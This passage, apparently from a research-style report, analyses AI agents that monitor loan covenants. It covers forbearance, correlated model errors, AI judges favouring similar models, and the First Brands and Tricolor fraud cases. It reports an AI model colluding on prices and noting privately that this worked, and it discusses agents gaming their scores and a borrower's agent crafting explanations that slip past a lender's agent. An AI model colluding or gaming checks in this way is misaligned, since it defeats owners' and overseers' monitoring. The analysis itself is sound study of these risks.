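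If the scoring is poorly designed, however, forbearance could be easier to sustain than a high price. A seller has an incentive to undercut in every round, but a lender's agent that loses points whenever it records a breach has no incentive to enforce. The finding that language models seldom punish each other is then not reassuring, because this forbearance doesn't depend on punishment.

The two sides of a loan also have different powers and usually act in turn. A lender can demand repayment of the whole loan, while a borrower can only withhold things such as fees, data or future business. Sellers can answer a price cut with one of their own and return to the old price a round later, but enforcing a loan may push the borrower into default and end the relationship. A learning agent would therefore get few chances to see what happens after it enforces.

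A lender's agent and a borrower's agent may be able to cooperate despite seeing different things, although Keppo and colleagues' result on unequal data might suggest that they would struggle. The borrower's agent always knows whether the lender has enforced. The lender's agent may not notice when the borrower's agent withholds a favour, such as providing complete data, but it does not need to catch every case. In the favour-exchange example, the lender's agent needs a discount factor of 2/3. Keppo and colleagues' formula for imperfect detection implies that, at the same discount factor, noticing one withheld favour in six would be enough to deter the borrower's agent from withholding them.

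A five-year loan has only 20 quarterly tests. Lee's all-Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 rounds, so two language models might settle into a pattern during a single loan. Keppo and colleagues' pairs took longer. They met the test for stability after 195 rounds on average, though the test itself required 100 rounds of similar prices.

Most of these experiments also kept the agents from talking to each other, but a borrower and a lender exchange messages all the time, which can make explicit collusion possible. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* describes a simulation by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted privately that its coordination had worked. Agents that can talk may still not enforce an agreement. In the trading experiment, one model used most of its messages to suggest acting together, but it never made a threat,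 and no trader responded when another stopped cooperating.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments has a lender's agent and a borrower's agent both learning to handle a loan with covenants. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to build from existing parts.

The simulated firm would owe 100 million and sometimes breach its covenant. Some breaches would come from a temporary fall in earnings, and others from a permanent decline in the business. The experimenter would know the cause of each breach, but the lender's agent would see only reports from the borrower's agent and a bank balance it could pay to check. The lender's agent could waive the breach, change the terms or enforce. The borrower's agent could send full or sparse reports, cut the firm's losses or let them continue, and choose whether to refinance with the same lender.

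The experimenter could then calculate the best decision for the owners in every case, and measure harm as the owners' loss from rescuing firms that were not worth saving. A count of waivers would be a worse measure because it would include waivers that were good for the owners.

Each pair of agents would play under two sets of scores. One would track how much money the owners made or lost, and the other would reward few reported losses, quick reviews and a clean covenant record. If harmful waivers appeared only under the second set, the scores would be the main cause. If they also appeared under the first, the agents would be failing to learn what their owners wanted. The experiment should also include the four learning conditions from Affonso's simulation.

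To find out why waivers continued, the experimenter could copy a loan mid-run, as *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* did with markets. In one copy, the borrower's agent would withhold its usual favour for a quarter. In another, the lender's agent would enforce once instead of waiving. Different patterns of behaviour afterwards would point to different causes.

| What happens after the forced change | Most likely cause of the waivers |
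|---|---|
| Each agent withdraws its favours when the other stops | An exchange of favours |
| Neither agent reacts, but waivers stop when the score changes | A score that rewards waiving |
| Neither agent reacts, and waivers continue after the score changes | A habit |
| Waivers fall once the agent sees what enforcing would have earned | Too little experience of enforcement |

A few checks would make the results easier to trust. If agents instructed to trade favours don't show the first pattern, the test is too weak to detect it. Agents that care only about the current quarter should not trade favours. The experimenter could also give both agents a discount factor of 0.8 and vary how much a waiver lowers the payoff of the lender's agent, so that an exchange needs a factor of at least 0.5 in some runs and 0.9 in others. Strategic agents should keep trading favours in the first case and stop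 in the second, while agents acting from habit would behave the same in both.

The experiment should vary whether the agents know which quarter is the last and whether they can exchange messages, and it should test several models and set-ups on each side. Each condition would probably need more than 20 runs, because Lee's results varied so much between runs of the same market that averages over 20 runs were still imprecise.

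## Errors that both sides share

A lender's agent and a borrower's agent can let a breach pass, even if neither gains from it, because both make the same mistake. Their errors are correlated if they occur on the same cases more often than they would by chance. This is most likely when both agents run on the same AI model, or on models trained on much the same text. That overlap is plausible because a few companies supply many of the models that financial firms use.

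### One doubtful add-back

The firm in the earlier example owes 100 million and breaches its covenant with a ratio of 4.5, unless it can add back the 3 million it spent on closing a warehouse. If it also closed a warehouse in each of the two previous years, the cost is recurring and hardly qualifies as an add-back, so on a strict reading the firm is in breach.

The borrower's agent has to decide how to treat the 3 million. Its model may have learned from thousands of company reports that list closure costs as one-off items. If so, the agent will probably add the cost back, calculate adjusted earnings of 25 million and certify a ratio of exactly 4.0, just within the limit. The lender's agent then recomputes the ratio from the accounts. It reads the same contract and description of the cost, and because its model learned from similar reports, it also adds the 3 million back. The two ratios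 match, so no analyst gets an alert.

This case is invented, but it shows why a shared error is hard to find. Neither agent has lied or done the other a favour, so their messages contain nothing suspicious, and changing how either agent is scored would make no difference. The firm's managers also believe that they have met the covenant, so they feel no pressure from the debt to cut costs. An analyst who compared three years of certificates would see the pattern, but has no reason to compare them when the figures match.

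### What a second check is worth

Suppose the borrower's agent mistakenly leaves 10% of breaches off its certificates, and the lender's agent also misses 10% of breaches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. More generally, if each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is r, then

share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%.

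| Correlation between misses | Breaches that both agents miss | Of the breaches the borrower's agent misses, share the lender's agent also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 91% |

The last column matters most to the lender, which needs its agent to catch the breaches that the certificates leave out. If the lender tested its agent on a random set of breaches, the agent would catch 90% of them, whatever the correlation. Two independent agents that each miss one breach in ten would both miss about one breach in 100. Two agents with a correlation of 0.6 would each have to miss only about one in 60 to match that.

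A lender's agent that catches far more breaches than the borrower's agent would still limit the damage, because the number of breaches both miss can't exceed the number the better agent misses.

### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

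The 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong on the same question, and it is not the same as the correlation of 0.6 in the example. Both rates matter for the add-back. If the lender's agent had also misread the contract but arrived at earnings of 26 million, its figure would not have matched the certificate, and an analyst would have investigated.

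Buying models from different suppliers may help only a little. On Helm, two models from the same company shared a wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. Accuracy made a much bigger difference. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared a wrong answer 13.5 points more often than two average models. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

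In the same study, 20 models also rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a loan monitor's work because it involves judging documents. The models' departures from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since one unusual human rating would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

A lender's agent that reads a borrower's reasons for an add-back is acting as a judge of another model's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity builds on an older one that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

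similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, two independent agents would both catch or both miss a breach 82% of the time. Two agents with a correlation of 0.6 would do so 92.8% of the time, so their similarity is (0.928 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.6. For two equally accurate agents that answer yes or no, this similarity equals the correlation. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

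Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. The preference extended beyond models from the same family. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was judging ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

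Shared mistakes can produce this result even if the judge does not favor a familiar style. A judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. So if the borrower's agent had the better model and correctly left the 3 million out, a lender's agent with a weaker model might tell it to put the cost back in.

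A dishonest borrower could exploit a shared model on purpose. Its agent could test explanations on its own copy of the model and send the lender only one that passes.

Both studies found that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike. These models also make fewer mistakes, but the greater similarity offsets part of that benefit. Suppose better models cut the share of breaches each agent misses from 10% to 4%, while the correlation between the two agents' misses rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The share of breaches that both agents miss would fall only from 3.7% to 3.2%.

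**Forecasts.** To decide on a waiver, a lender also has to predict whether the firm will recover. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

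That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each error is the model's forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so the outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. If half of the events happened and two forecasters picked their probabilities at random, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75.

All three models overestimated the chance that the answer was "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The effect on a loan could depend on how the question is worded. The shared bias favours a waiver if both agents consider whether the firm will recover, but enforcement if they consider whether it will default.

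Human reviewers may share some of the models' biases. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases across five topics closely resembled the models'. With only five topics, the result falls just short of statistical significance. The human forecasts were still much more accurate overall.

None of these studies tested covenant checks. The nearest evidence comes from Hall and Eiers, who compared two separately trained models and found that they sometimes misread a covenant in the same way. Those models had a common starting point, so the result is weak evidence about two agents from different suppliers. Two agents built on the same model might also differ more than the studies suggest, because the software around a model affects its answers.

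### Similar models or hard cases

Two models may fail on the same questions because the models are alike or because the questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues did not separate these explanations. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.

Two agents whose models have nothing in common could also both miss 6.4% of breaches. Suppose about 16% of breaches are hard to recognise, and each agent misses 64% of these but catches all the others. Each agent still misses 10% of all breaches. Even if their mistakes on the hard breaches are independent, both agents miss 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of them, or 6.4% of all breaches.

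Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, the unexplained similarity between models became much smaller, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

That does not prove the models are independent, because the method learns which questions are hard from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared unrelated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The similarity reappeared as they added more companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the Hugging Face models show some real similarity, with models from the same developers or families tending to cluster together, but that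 the Helm data cannot settle the question.

The owners lose the same money whether the shared errors come from similar models or from cases that are hard for every model, but the lender would need to respond differently. A different model might catch errors caused by similarity. For hard cases, the lender would do better to get more evidence, such as the firm's closure costs for earlier years.

A case missing from the training data can be hard for every model trained on that data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a theoretical paper, describes models that fail together because their shared data happens to contain no examples of a rare group. If an unusual earnings clause appears in one contract in 1,000, a training set of 1,000 contracts has a 37% chance of omitting it. With 5,000 contracts, the chance is below 1%. Training another model on the same 1,000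 contracts would not supply the missing example.

### When everyone reads the same false records

In the add-back case, both agents misinterpreted accurate accounts. If the accounts are false, even two completely different models will reach the same wrong answer. Suppose the firm really did earn 25 million but has hidden 30 million of its 130 million of debt. Its true ratio of debt to earnings is 130 ÷ 25 = 5.2, but every system that reads its accounts will calculate 100 ÷ 25 = 4.0.

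Two US companies that collapsed in September 2025 show that many lenders can fail together in this way without any AI model misreading a document. First Brands, which sold replacement car parts, went bankrupt with $12 million in its corporate bank accounts and more than $9 billion in liabilities. *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) describes the charges against the company's founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward. Prosecutors allege that the company raised money on invoices for sales that never happened, inflated other invoices and pledged some of them to more than one lender. They also allege that it kept large debts off its balance sheet by borrowing through companies that Patrick James owned.

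Another allegation resembles the add-back case. Employees allegedly made adjustments to the accounts that they could not support, to reach financial targets set by Patrick James. They are also said to have kept files comparing the true figures with the altered ones, so this was not an honest misreading.

The brothers have pleaded not guilty. A former executive, Peter Brumbergs, has admitted falsifying financial statements, inflating invoices and double-pledging collateral (Bloomberg Law, *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea*, 2026). The company's former chief financial officer has also pleaded guilty (Bloomberg Law, *First Brands Ex-CFO Pleads Guilty, Turns on James Brothers*, 2026).

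First Brands' many lenders were not independent checks on one another. According to National Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion* (2026), several of its financing programmes relied on the same reports, which the company had prepared itself. Nobody could later match those reports to actual invoices, stock or payments.

Tricolor sold cars on credit to people with poor credit records, then borrowed against the car loans. FDIC-OIG's *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025), a release from the inspector general of the US deposit insurer, describes charges that Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral by August 2025 but owned only about $1.4 billion. Some of the gap allegedly came from pledging the same loans to several lenders, and some from altering data to make nearly worthless loans look acceptable.

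Three former Tricolor executives have pleaded guilty, while the founder, Daniel Chu, is fighting the case, according to National Law Review's *Federal Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing on Motion to Suppress* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, Barclays, Others Owed $613 Million Under Tricolor Loan* (2025) reports losses at large, experienced banks, including a $170 million loss at JPMorgan and a £110 million charge at Barclays.

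### What AI would have caught

Whether AI would have exposed these problems depends mostly on which records it could see. Bloomberg Law's *Tricolor Records Show Same Cars Tied to Thousands of Loans* (2025) reports that an initial review after Tricolor's bankruptcy found at least 29,000 of its roughly 70,000 active loans shared details such as vehicle identification numbers with another loan. A very simple program can find these duplicates, but it needs the full set of records.

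Suppose a borrower pledges 10,000 loans to each of two banks, and 4,000 of those loans appear on both banks' lists. Neither bank will find a repeated vehicle number by searching its own list, but anyone who has both lists can find all 4,000. *Double Trouble in Tricolor*, by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, blames the duplicates on a failure of attention rather than a lack of access to the information, but that could be true only of someone who could see more than one lender's records.

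Such a search would probably raise few false alarms. Auto Finance News' *Tricolor collapse sends Fifth Third on a hunt for bad collateral* reports that Fifth Third, a bank that expected to lose money on Tricolor, checked the rest of its loan collateral and found two discrepancies among 120,000 vehicles.

AI could also look for loans that Tricolor had marked as up to date when the customer had stopped paying. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) alleges that the defendants manipulated loan data to make defaulted loans appear up to date. The lawyer Nick Stainthorpe suggests in Alternative Credit Investor's *Can AI address private credit fraud?* (2026) that software could compare a borrower's lending records with the cash entering its bank accounts. A loan marked as up to date that had brought in no money for three months would then stand out.

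The borrower might still explain the discrepancy away. According to the indictment, when lenders raised problems with the collateral in the summer of 2025, Chu proposed blaming some of the problems on nonexistent policies that let customers defer payments. A language model might well accept this explanation, because many lenders do allow deferrals. But in a secretly recorded call, Chu said it "would be a problem" if an auditor asked to see the data on Tricolor's own screens.

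Some checks have to be done in person. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tricolor May Have ‘Overstated’ Vehicle Inventory, Lender Says* (2025), one of Tricolor's lenders and its advisers visited 65 of the company's car lots and identified 5,405 vehicles, whereas the bankruptcy trustee had disclosed almost 10,000. The lender attributed part of the difference to another cause, but a system that only read Tricolor's files could not have discovered the rest.

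At First Brands, even comparing reported sales with the bank account might not have revealed a problem. Federal prosecutors allege that Patrick James moved borrowed money through a separate collections company and several subsidiaries so that it looked like customer payments when it reached First Brands. A lender's agent would have found cash that seemed to match the reported sales. To expose the scheme, it would have had to trace the payments back to the accounts they came from or ask the customers what they had paid.

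## Waivers, renegotiation and the credibility of covenants

A lender that traces every payment and finds a breach still has to decide how to respond. Demanding immediate repayment often leaves both sides worse off than a waiver would. A covenant restrains managers only if they expect a breach to have consequences for them, and managers who foresee a waiver may expect only minor ones.

### Money already spent

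The idea of the soft budget constraint comes from the economist János Kornai, who studied socialist firms around 1980. The firms knew that the state would cover their losses, so they paid little attention to profit. Most explanations for these bailouts were political, such as governments' wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that a lender interested only in profit can end up bailing out firms too.

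In their model, a manager knows from the start whether a project is good or poor, but the bank finds out only after paying for the first stage. As an invented example, suppose each stage costs 10 million. A good project finishes after one stage and pays the bank 14 million. A poor one pays nothing unless the bank funds a second stage, in which case it pays 13 million.

| Project | Bank's profit (millions) | Effect on the manager |
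|---|---|---|
| Good | +4 | Gains |
| Poor, stopped after one stage | −10 | Loses |
| Poor, continued to the end | −7 | Gains |

A bank that has already spent 10 million on a poor project loses less by spending another 10 million to get back 13 million than by stopping, although it would not knowingly have spent the full 20 million at the start. The manager benefits from a finished project, for example through a better reputation, but not from one that the bank stops. Managers with poor projects therefore apply only if they expect the bank to continue, which it does. The bank could promise in advance to stop, but both sides would later prefer to abandon the promise. As long as more than 64% of applicants have good projects, the bank still makes money on average and keeps lending.

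Legacy debt gives a lender much the same reason to continue. A borrower's agent might also take on poor projects if its score rose with each finished project and fell with each cancelled one.

### Whether more lenders make the threat stronger

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to split the money between two banks. If the first bank has only 10 million, it needs a second bank to fund the second stage, and it must promise that bank part of the proceeds. The first bank then gains less from monitoring the project, so it monitors less. The second bank cannot see how much monitoring took place, but it can predict that there was less. If weaker monitoring cuts the project's final value from 13 million to 9 million, nobody will pay another 10 million to finish it. Managers with poor projects then have no reason to apply for funding. However, lenders also refuse to continue with good projects that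 are slow to pay off.

This remedy depends on the second bank not knowing how well the first bank monitored, and AI could change that. If the first bank's agent kept a record of its monitoring that other lenders could check, the second bank would ask for a smaller share when the monitoring was good. In the model, the first bank would then monitor as carefully as a single bank does. The project would again be worth 13 million, so the threat to stop it would no longer be credible.

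Bolton and Scharfstein (1996) studied a different benefit of having several lenders. A firm that can afford to pay may still default strategically, hoping to settle for less. Suppose a firm is worth 130 million, owes 100 million, and would raise 60 million in a liquidation. If it offers 70 million, a single lender is better off accepting, and the shareholders keep 60 million instead of 30 million. With several lenders, the talks might fail 60% of the time and end in liquidation. Default would then leave shareholders with 0.4 × 60 = 24 million on average, less than the 30 million they keep if the firm pays in full, so the firm pays.

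The same difficulty hurts firms that really cannot pay. If bad luck has reduced the firm's value to 80 million, each failed negotiation destroys 20 million. Bolton and Scharfstein conclude that the best debt structure balances deterrence against this waste.

Real lenders do not fit the theory neatly. *Renegotiation of financial contracts* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) followed 1,000 loans to listed US companies and found that the number of lenders was only weakly related to whether the parties renegotiated. *Debt flexibility* (Bidder, Crouzet and colleagues, 2025) studied about 391,000 loans by large US banks and found that 56% of syndicated loans, which several lenders share, had their interest rate or maturity changed at least once, compared with 37% of loans with a single lender. The paper's main explanation is that monitoring has a fixed cost, which is worth paying only on large loans. Having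 more lenders did make changes less likely, but the effect was too small to matter much.

Disagreement among lenders may help a borrower that breaches a covenant, because when enforcement needs a vote, a failed vote leaves the breach unenforced. Bird and colleagues found that lenders were 4 percentage points less likely to enforce a breach when more of them had to agree before acting. This differs from Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, in which failed talks destroy the firm.

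### What firms did after a breach

The best evidence that covenants restrain managers comes from US companies that broke them. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) compared firms on either side of their covenant limits. If a covenant requires a net worth of at least $1 billion, a firm with $1.05 billion and a firm with $0.95 billion should have similar prospects, but only the second firm's lender has the right to intervene. After a breach, firms' quarterly capital spending fell by about 1% of their capital, or 13% from its previous level.

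The cuts were concentrated in firms whose managers were harder to trust or to supervise:

| Type of firm | Fall in quarterly investment (% of capital) | Comparison group | Fall in quarterly investment (% of capital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cash holdings | 2.1 | Small cash holdings | 0.2 |
| One lender | 2.3 | Large group of lenders | 0.3 |
| No past dealings with the lender | 1.7 | Long-time lender | 0.2 |

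Jensen's theory of free cash flow predicts this difference between cash-rich and cash-poor firms. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* adds that firms in breach cut back mainly in side businesses and at less productive sites, especially where managers' interests differed most from shareholders'.

Nini and colleagues reported in 2012 that between 10% and 20% of US public companies disclose a covenant breach in any given year. In the 2009 version of their study, the chance that a firm forced out its chief executive rose from about 1.5% before a breach to roughly 4% in the quarter after it. Total assets grew by 10% in the year before the breach and shrank by 6% in the year after. Operating cash flow fell for the five quarters before the breach and then recovered. The firms' shares returned about 5% a year more than comparable investments in the months after the breach,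 so shareholders seem to have gained from the lender's intervention.

The breach seems to have prompted the cutbacks, which weren't just a response to the firms' existing troubles. Performance had been getting worse for a year or more, but the changes came right after the breach, and Nini and colleagues controlled for the firms' earnings, debt and other accounting measures.

Lenders brought about these changes while waiving almost every breach. In September 2005, for example, Digital Generation Systems broke a limit on its debt. Its managers had little reason to fear liquidation, but in return for a waiver, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved its capital spending limit. The company had strong cash flow the following year.

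Managers may also cut investment before a lender asks for anything. Chava and Roberts's figures imply that their firms had been investing about 7.7% of capital per quarter. Bird and colleagues estimate that lenders respond to only 11% of breaches. If only those firms had cut investment, each would have had to cut it by about 9% of capital to produce the average fall that Chava and Roberts found, which is more than it was investing. The samples differ, but the mismatch suggests that lenders apply pressure that firms never disclose, or that managers act because they are unsure what the lender will do. That uncertainty would disappear if a borrower's agent could predict exactly when a lender's agent would grant a waiver.

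Renegotiation does not in itself show that a lender is weak. Roberts and Sufi found that borrowers and lenders changed the size, interest rate or maturity of 75% of loans before they were due, and of more than 90% of those lasting over a year. Fewer than 18% of these renegotiations were linked to a covenant breach or missed payment. Many gave stronger borrowers more credit or a lower rate. Roberts later found in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or about once every nine months.

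### Relief and hidden distress in private credit

Private credit funds have recently had more covenant breaches. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports that the investment bank Houlihan Lokey's default rate, which includes covenant breaches, rose from 0.8% of loan principal in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.5% in the third. Covenant breaches accounted for about 98% of the increase. One of the bank's managing directors said that a breach often ends in a waiver or amendment, not a loss.

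Lenders can also give a borrower more time to repay. The rating agency KBRA (2026) reports that the share of mid-sized private credit borrowers with debt due by the end of 2026 fell from 8% to 6% in one quarter, which it takes as a sign that lenders and borrowers are working together on maturities. KBRA also counted a record 92 borrowers that had missed a payment, were about to miss one, or had avoided missing one only because their lenders or owners stepped in.

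A third form of relief is payment in kind, which lets a borrower pay interest by taking on more debt. Lincoln International's *Private Credit Firms Clamp Down on Loan Sweeteners in Fear of "Shadow Defaults"* (2026) put its use at 11% of outstanding private credit loans in the second quarter of 2026. The Financial Stability Board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) puts it at about 12%. In roughly half of those cases, the borrower started deferring interest partway through the loan, without having planned to from the start.

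Lincoln, which values loans for private credit funds, calls unplanned payment-in-kind (PIK) interest "bad PIK". Bloomberg's *Private Companies Are Deferring Loan Payments at a Higher Rate* (2026) reports that, by Lincoln's count, the share of loans with bad PIK rose from 2.5% at the end of 2021 to 6.4% at the end of 2025. Debt at these companies rose from about 40% of their value to about 76%.

Deferred interest alone would not explain that increase. Suppose a company worth 250 million owes 100 million, or 40% of its value. If it defers all its interest for three years at 10%, its debt grows to 133 million, or 53% of its value. To reach 76%, the company would also have to lose about 30% of its value or borrow much more. Many of these companies were therefore probably getting weaker while they deferred their payments.

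The Financial Stability Board cites a study of US lending funds in which borrowers usually had a 3% chance of falling behind on a loan in the next quarter. That chance was 1 to 2 percentage points higher when a borrower started deferring interest. Most of these borrowers therefore did not fall behind that quarter, and some companies defer interest because they have a good use for the cash. Companies with private equity owners were less likely to go from late payment to outright default, perhaps because their owners could put in more money.

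Default rates depend heavily on whether this kind of relief counts as default. The Financial Stability Board cites an estimate of about 1% for outright defaults, or about 5% including restructurings in which the lender in effect bails out the borrower. The rating agency Fitch counts some deferrals as defaults. Bloomberg's *US Private Credit Defaults Hit New Record of 6% in April* (2026) reports that Fitch's rate reached a record 6% in the year to April 2026. More than half of those defaults came from deferred interest or new payment in kind. Houlihan Lokey's rate nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, while an index by the law firm Proskauer (2026) fell slightly to 2.41%.

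Relief can work well. *Long-run Performance of Debt Renegotiations* found that the shares of firms that renegotiated their debt returned 13% more over three years than those of similar firms that did not. The difference was among the largest for firms that received waivers. Lenders presumably choose to help firms they expect to recover, so the waivers may not have caused all of the difference.

The terms the lender gets in return are a useful clue. Goodwin's *Debt Download* (2026) describes twelve recent extensions of syndicated loans, which are a separate market from private credit. Four borrowers also got a lower interest rate and slightly looser terms, which suggests that their lenders thought they were healthy. The other eight paid about 1.5 percentage points more in interest and accepted tighter terms. But a higher rate is a real cost only if the firm pays it in cash. If the firm pays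 it by taking on more debt, the lender can record more income while receiving no cash.

### When renegotiation costs almost nothing

AI agents could make waivers much cheaper to arrange. The borrower's agent could send its request, forecasts and proposed terms within minutes of a breach, and the lender's agent could reply just as fast. That would help sound firms, but it would also remove some of the expense and delay that deter managers from taking risks.

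In a hypothetical case, managers would gain 0.5 million from a risky expansion that raises the chance of a breach by 25 percentage points. A breach would cost them 2 million in legal work and delay, and 1 million in the fee and tighter terms that the lender demands. The expected cost is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 million, so they don't expand. If AI eliminates the legal work and delay, the expected cost falls to 0.25 million and they go ahead.

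The lender could restore the deterrent by raising the waiver fee from 1 million to more than 2 million. This would improve on the old arrangement, because the lender would receive money that both sides used to waste. But a lender's agent judged on quick reviews and smooth renewals has no reason to charge more. Unlike the cost of lawyers and delay, which deters managers even when the lender is lenient, a fee deters them only if the lender insists on it.

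Cheaper monitoring would probably also lead lenders and borrowers to change small loans more often. Bidder and colleagues found that the fixed cost of monitoring explains about half of the difference in how often syndicated and single-lender loans are changed. If AI eliminated that cost, the share of single-lender loans changed at least once would rise from 37% to about 46%. Small firms that now have rigid loans would gain flexibility in a bad year, and their managers would have less to fear from a breach.

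If each lender in a syndicate had its own agent, the agents could agree on a settlement much faster than people do. That would reduce the waste when a firm cannot pay, but a firm that can pay would have less to lose by choosing to default.

### When the contract enforces itself

The opposite approach is to decide the response in advance and let software carry it out. The loan agreement might give the lender's agent no power to grant a waiver and require it to demand repayment as soon as the ratio of debt to earnings passed 4, so the borrower's managers could not hope to talk the lender out of it.

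This example, again with invented numbers, compares the two designs. A firm owes 100 million and is worth 130 million if its managers follow a careful plan. There is a 10% chance that a flood will close its main factory for half a year. The firm would then break its covenant but would still be worth 120 million if it kept operating. The managers could instead choose a reckless expansion, which would certainly break the covenant and leave the firm worth 90 million. Liquidation raises 60 million in every case.

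If the lender's agent can grant waivers, it will grant one after either kind of breach. By waiting, the lender recovers 100 million after the flood and 90 million after the expansion, compared with the 60 million it would otherwise get. Managers who like to expand can foresee this, so they expand. The firm's shareholders then lose their whole stake of 30 million, and the lender loses 10 million.

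If enforcement is automatic, the same managers stick to the careful plan because an expansion would end in liquidation. But the software also liquidates the firm after a flood, and that liquidation destroys 60 million of value.

| Average value of the firm (millions) | Waiver whenever the lender gains | Automatic liquidation | Automatic spending freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who are careful anyway | 129 | 123 | 128.6 |
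| Managers who expand if they expect a waiver | 90 | 123 | 128.6 |

Automatic liquidation costs 6 million on average when the managers are careful anyway, and saves 33 million when they are not. It is the better of the first two designs if more than about 15% of managers would otherwise expand. If the chance of a flood were 40% instead of 10%, that threshold would rise to about 67%. Automatic enforcement therefore suits a firm whose breaches nearly always come from its managers' own choices much better than one exposed to events that the contract's drafters did not foresee.

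The last column shows a milder rule, under which a breach immediately stops all new spending but the lender's agent still decides whether to liquidate. The freeze blocks the expansion, so the managers gain nothing by trying it. It also delays some repairs after a flood, which costs the firm 4 million in this example. Many risky loans and bonds already have similar covenants, which restrict what a borrower may do once it passes a limit but do not let the lender take control. *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2023) found that investment falls suddenly and significantly when firms trigger these restrictions. So a rule set in advance can change what managers do without threatening to close the firm.

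Automatic liquidation may also be less credible than it looks. After the flood, both sides would want to override the software, because the lender would recover another 40 million and the shareholders would keep 20 million. If the owners of the two firms can rewrite the contract, managers will expect them to, and the threat of liquidation is as weak as in Dewatripont and Maskin's model.

One way around this is to give the firm a few weeks to repay the loan by borrowing elsewhere. A new lender has no old loan to protect, so it would lend 100 million to the flooded firm, which is worth 120 million, but not to the reckless one, which is worth 90 million. But the new lender would have to tell the two kinds of firm apart quickly, and in a credit crunch there might be no new lender. Bird and colleagues found that average enforcement by human lenders varied between 5% and 18% over the years they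 studied and was highest when credit was scarce.

Errors also do more damage when nobody can stop the software. If each quarterly check had a 1% chance of falsely reporting a breach, a sound firm would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm over a five-year loan. An analyst could clear up the mistake with a phone call, but in this example an automatic liquidation would destroy 70 million. The borrower's agent would also have far more reason to manipulate the figures. With a ratio of 4.5, an extra 3 million of add-backs might now save the firm a fee and some tighter terms, but under automatic liquidation it could decide whether the firm survives.

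## Safeguards and how they carry over to AI agents

A contract cannot settle in advance which firms are worth saving, so someone has to decide on waivers and someone else has to check those decisions. Banks have long used personnel controls to check their own staff. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published draft guidance on AI in finance. In it, the FSB suggested adapting personnel controls to AI agents and treating them as "synthetic employees", according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The FSB dropped that suggestion from the final version in October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB instead warned that AI agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected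 ways.

Controls designed for staff may still help a lender that uses AI, but only where the reason they work on people also applies to software.

### Replacing the monitor

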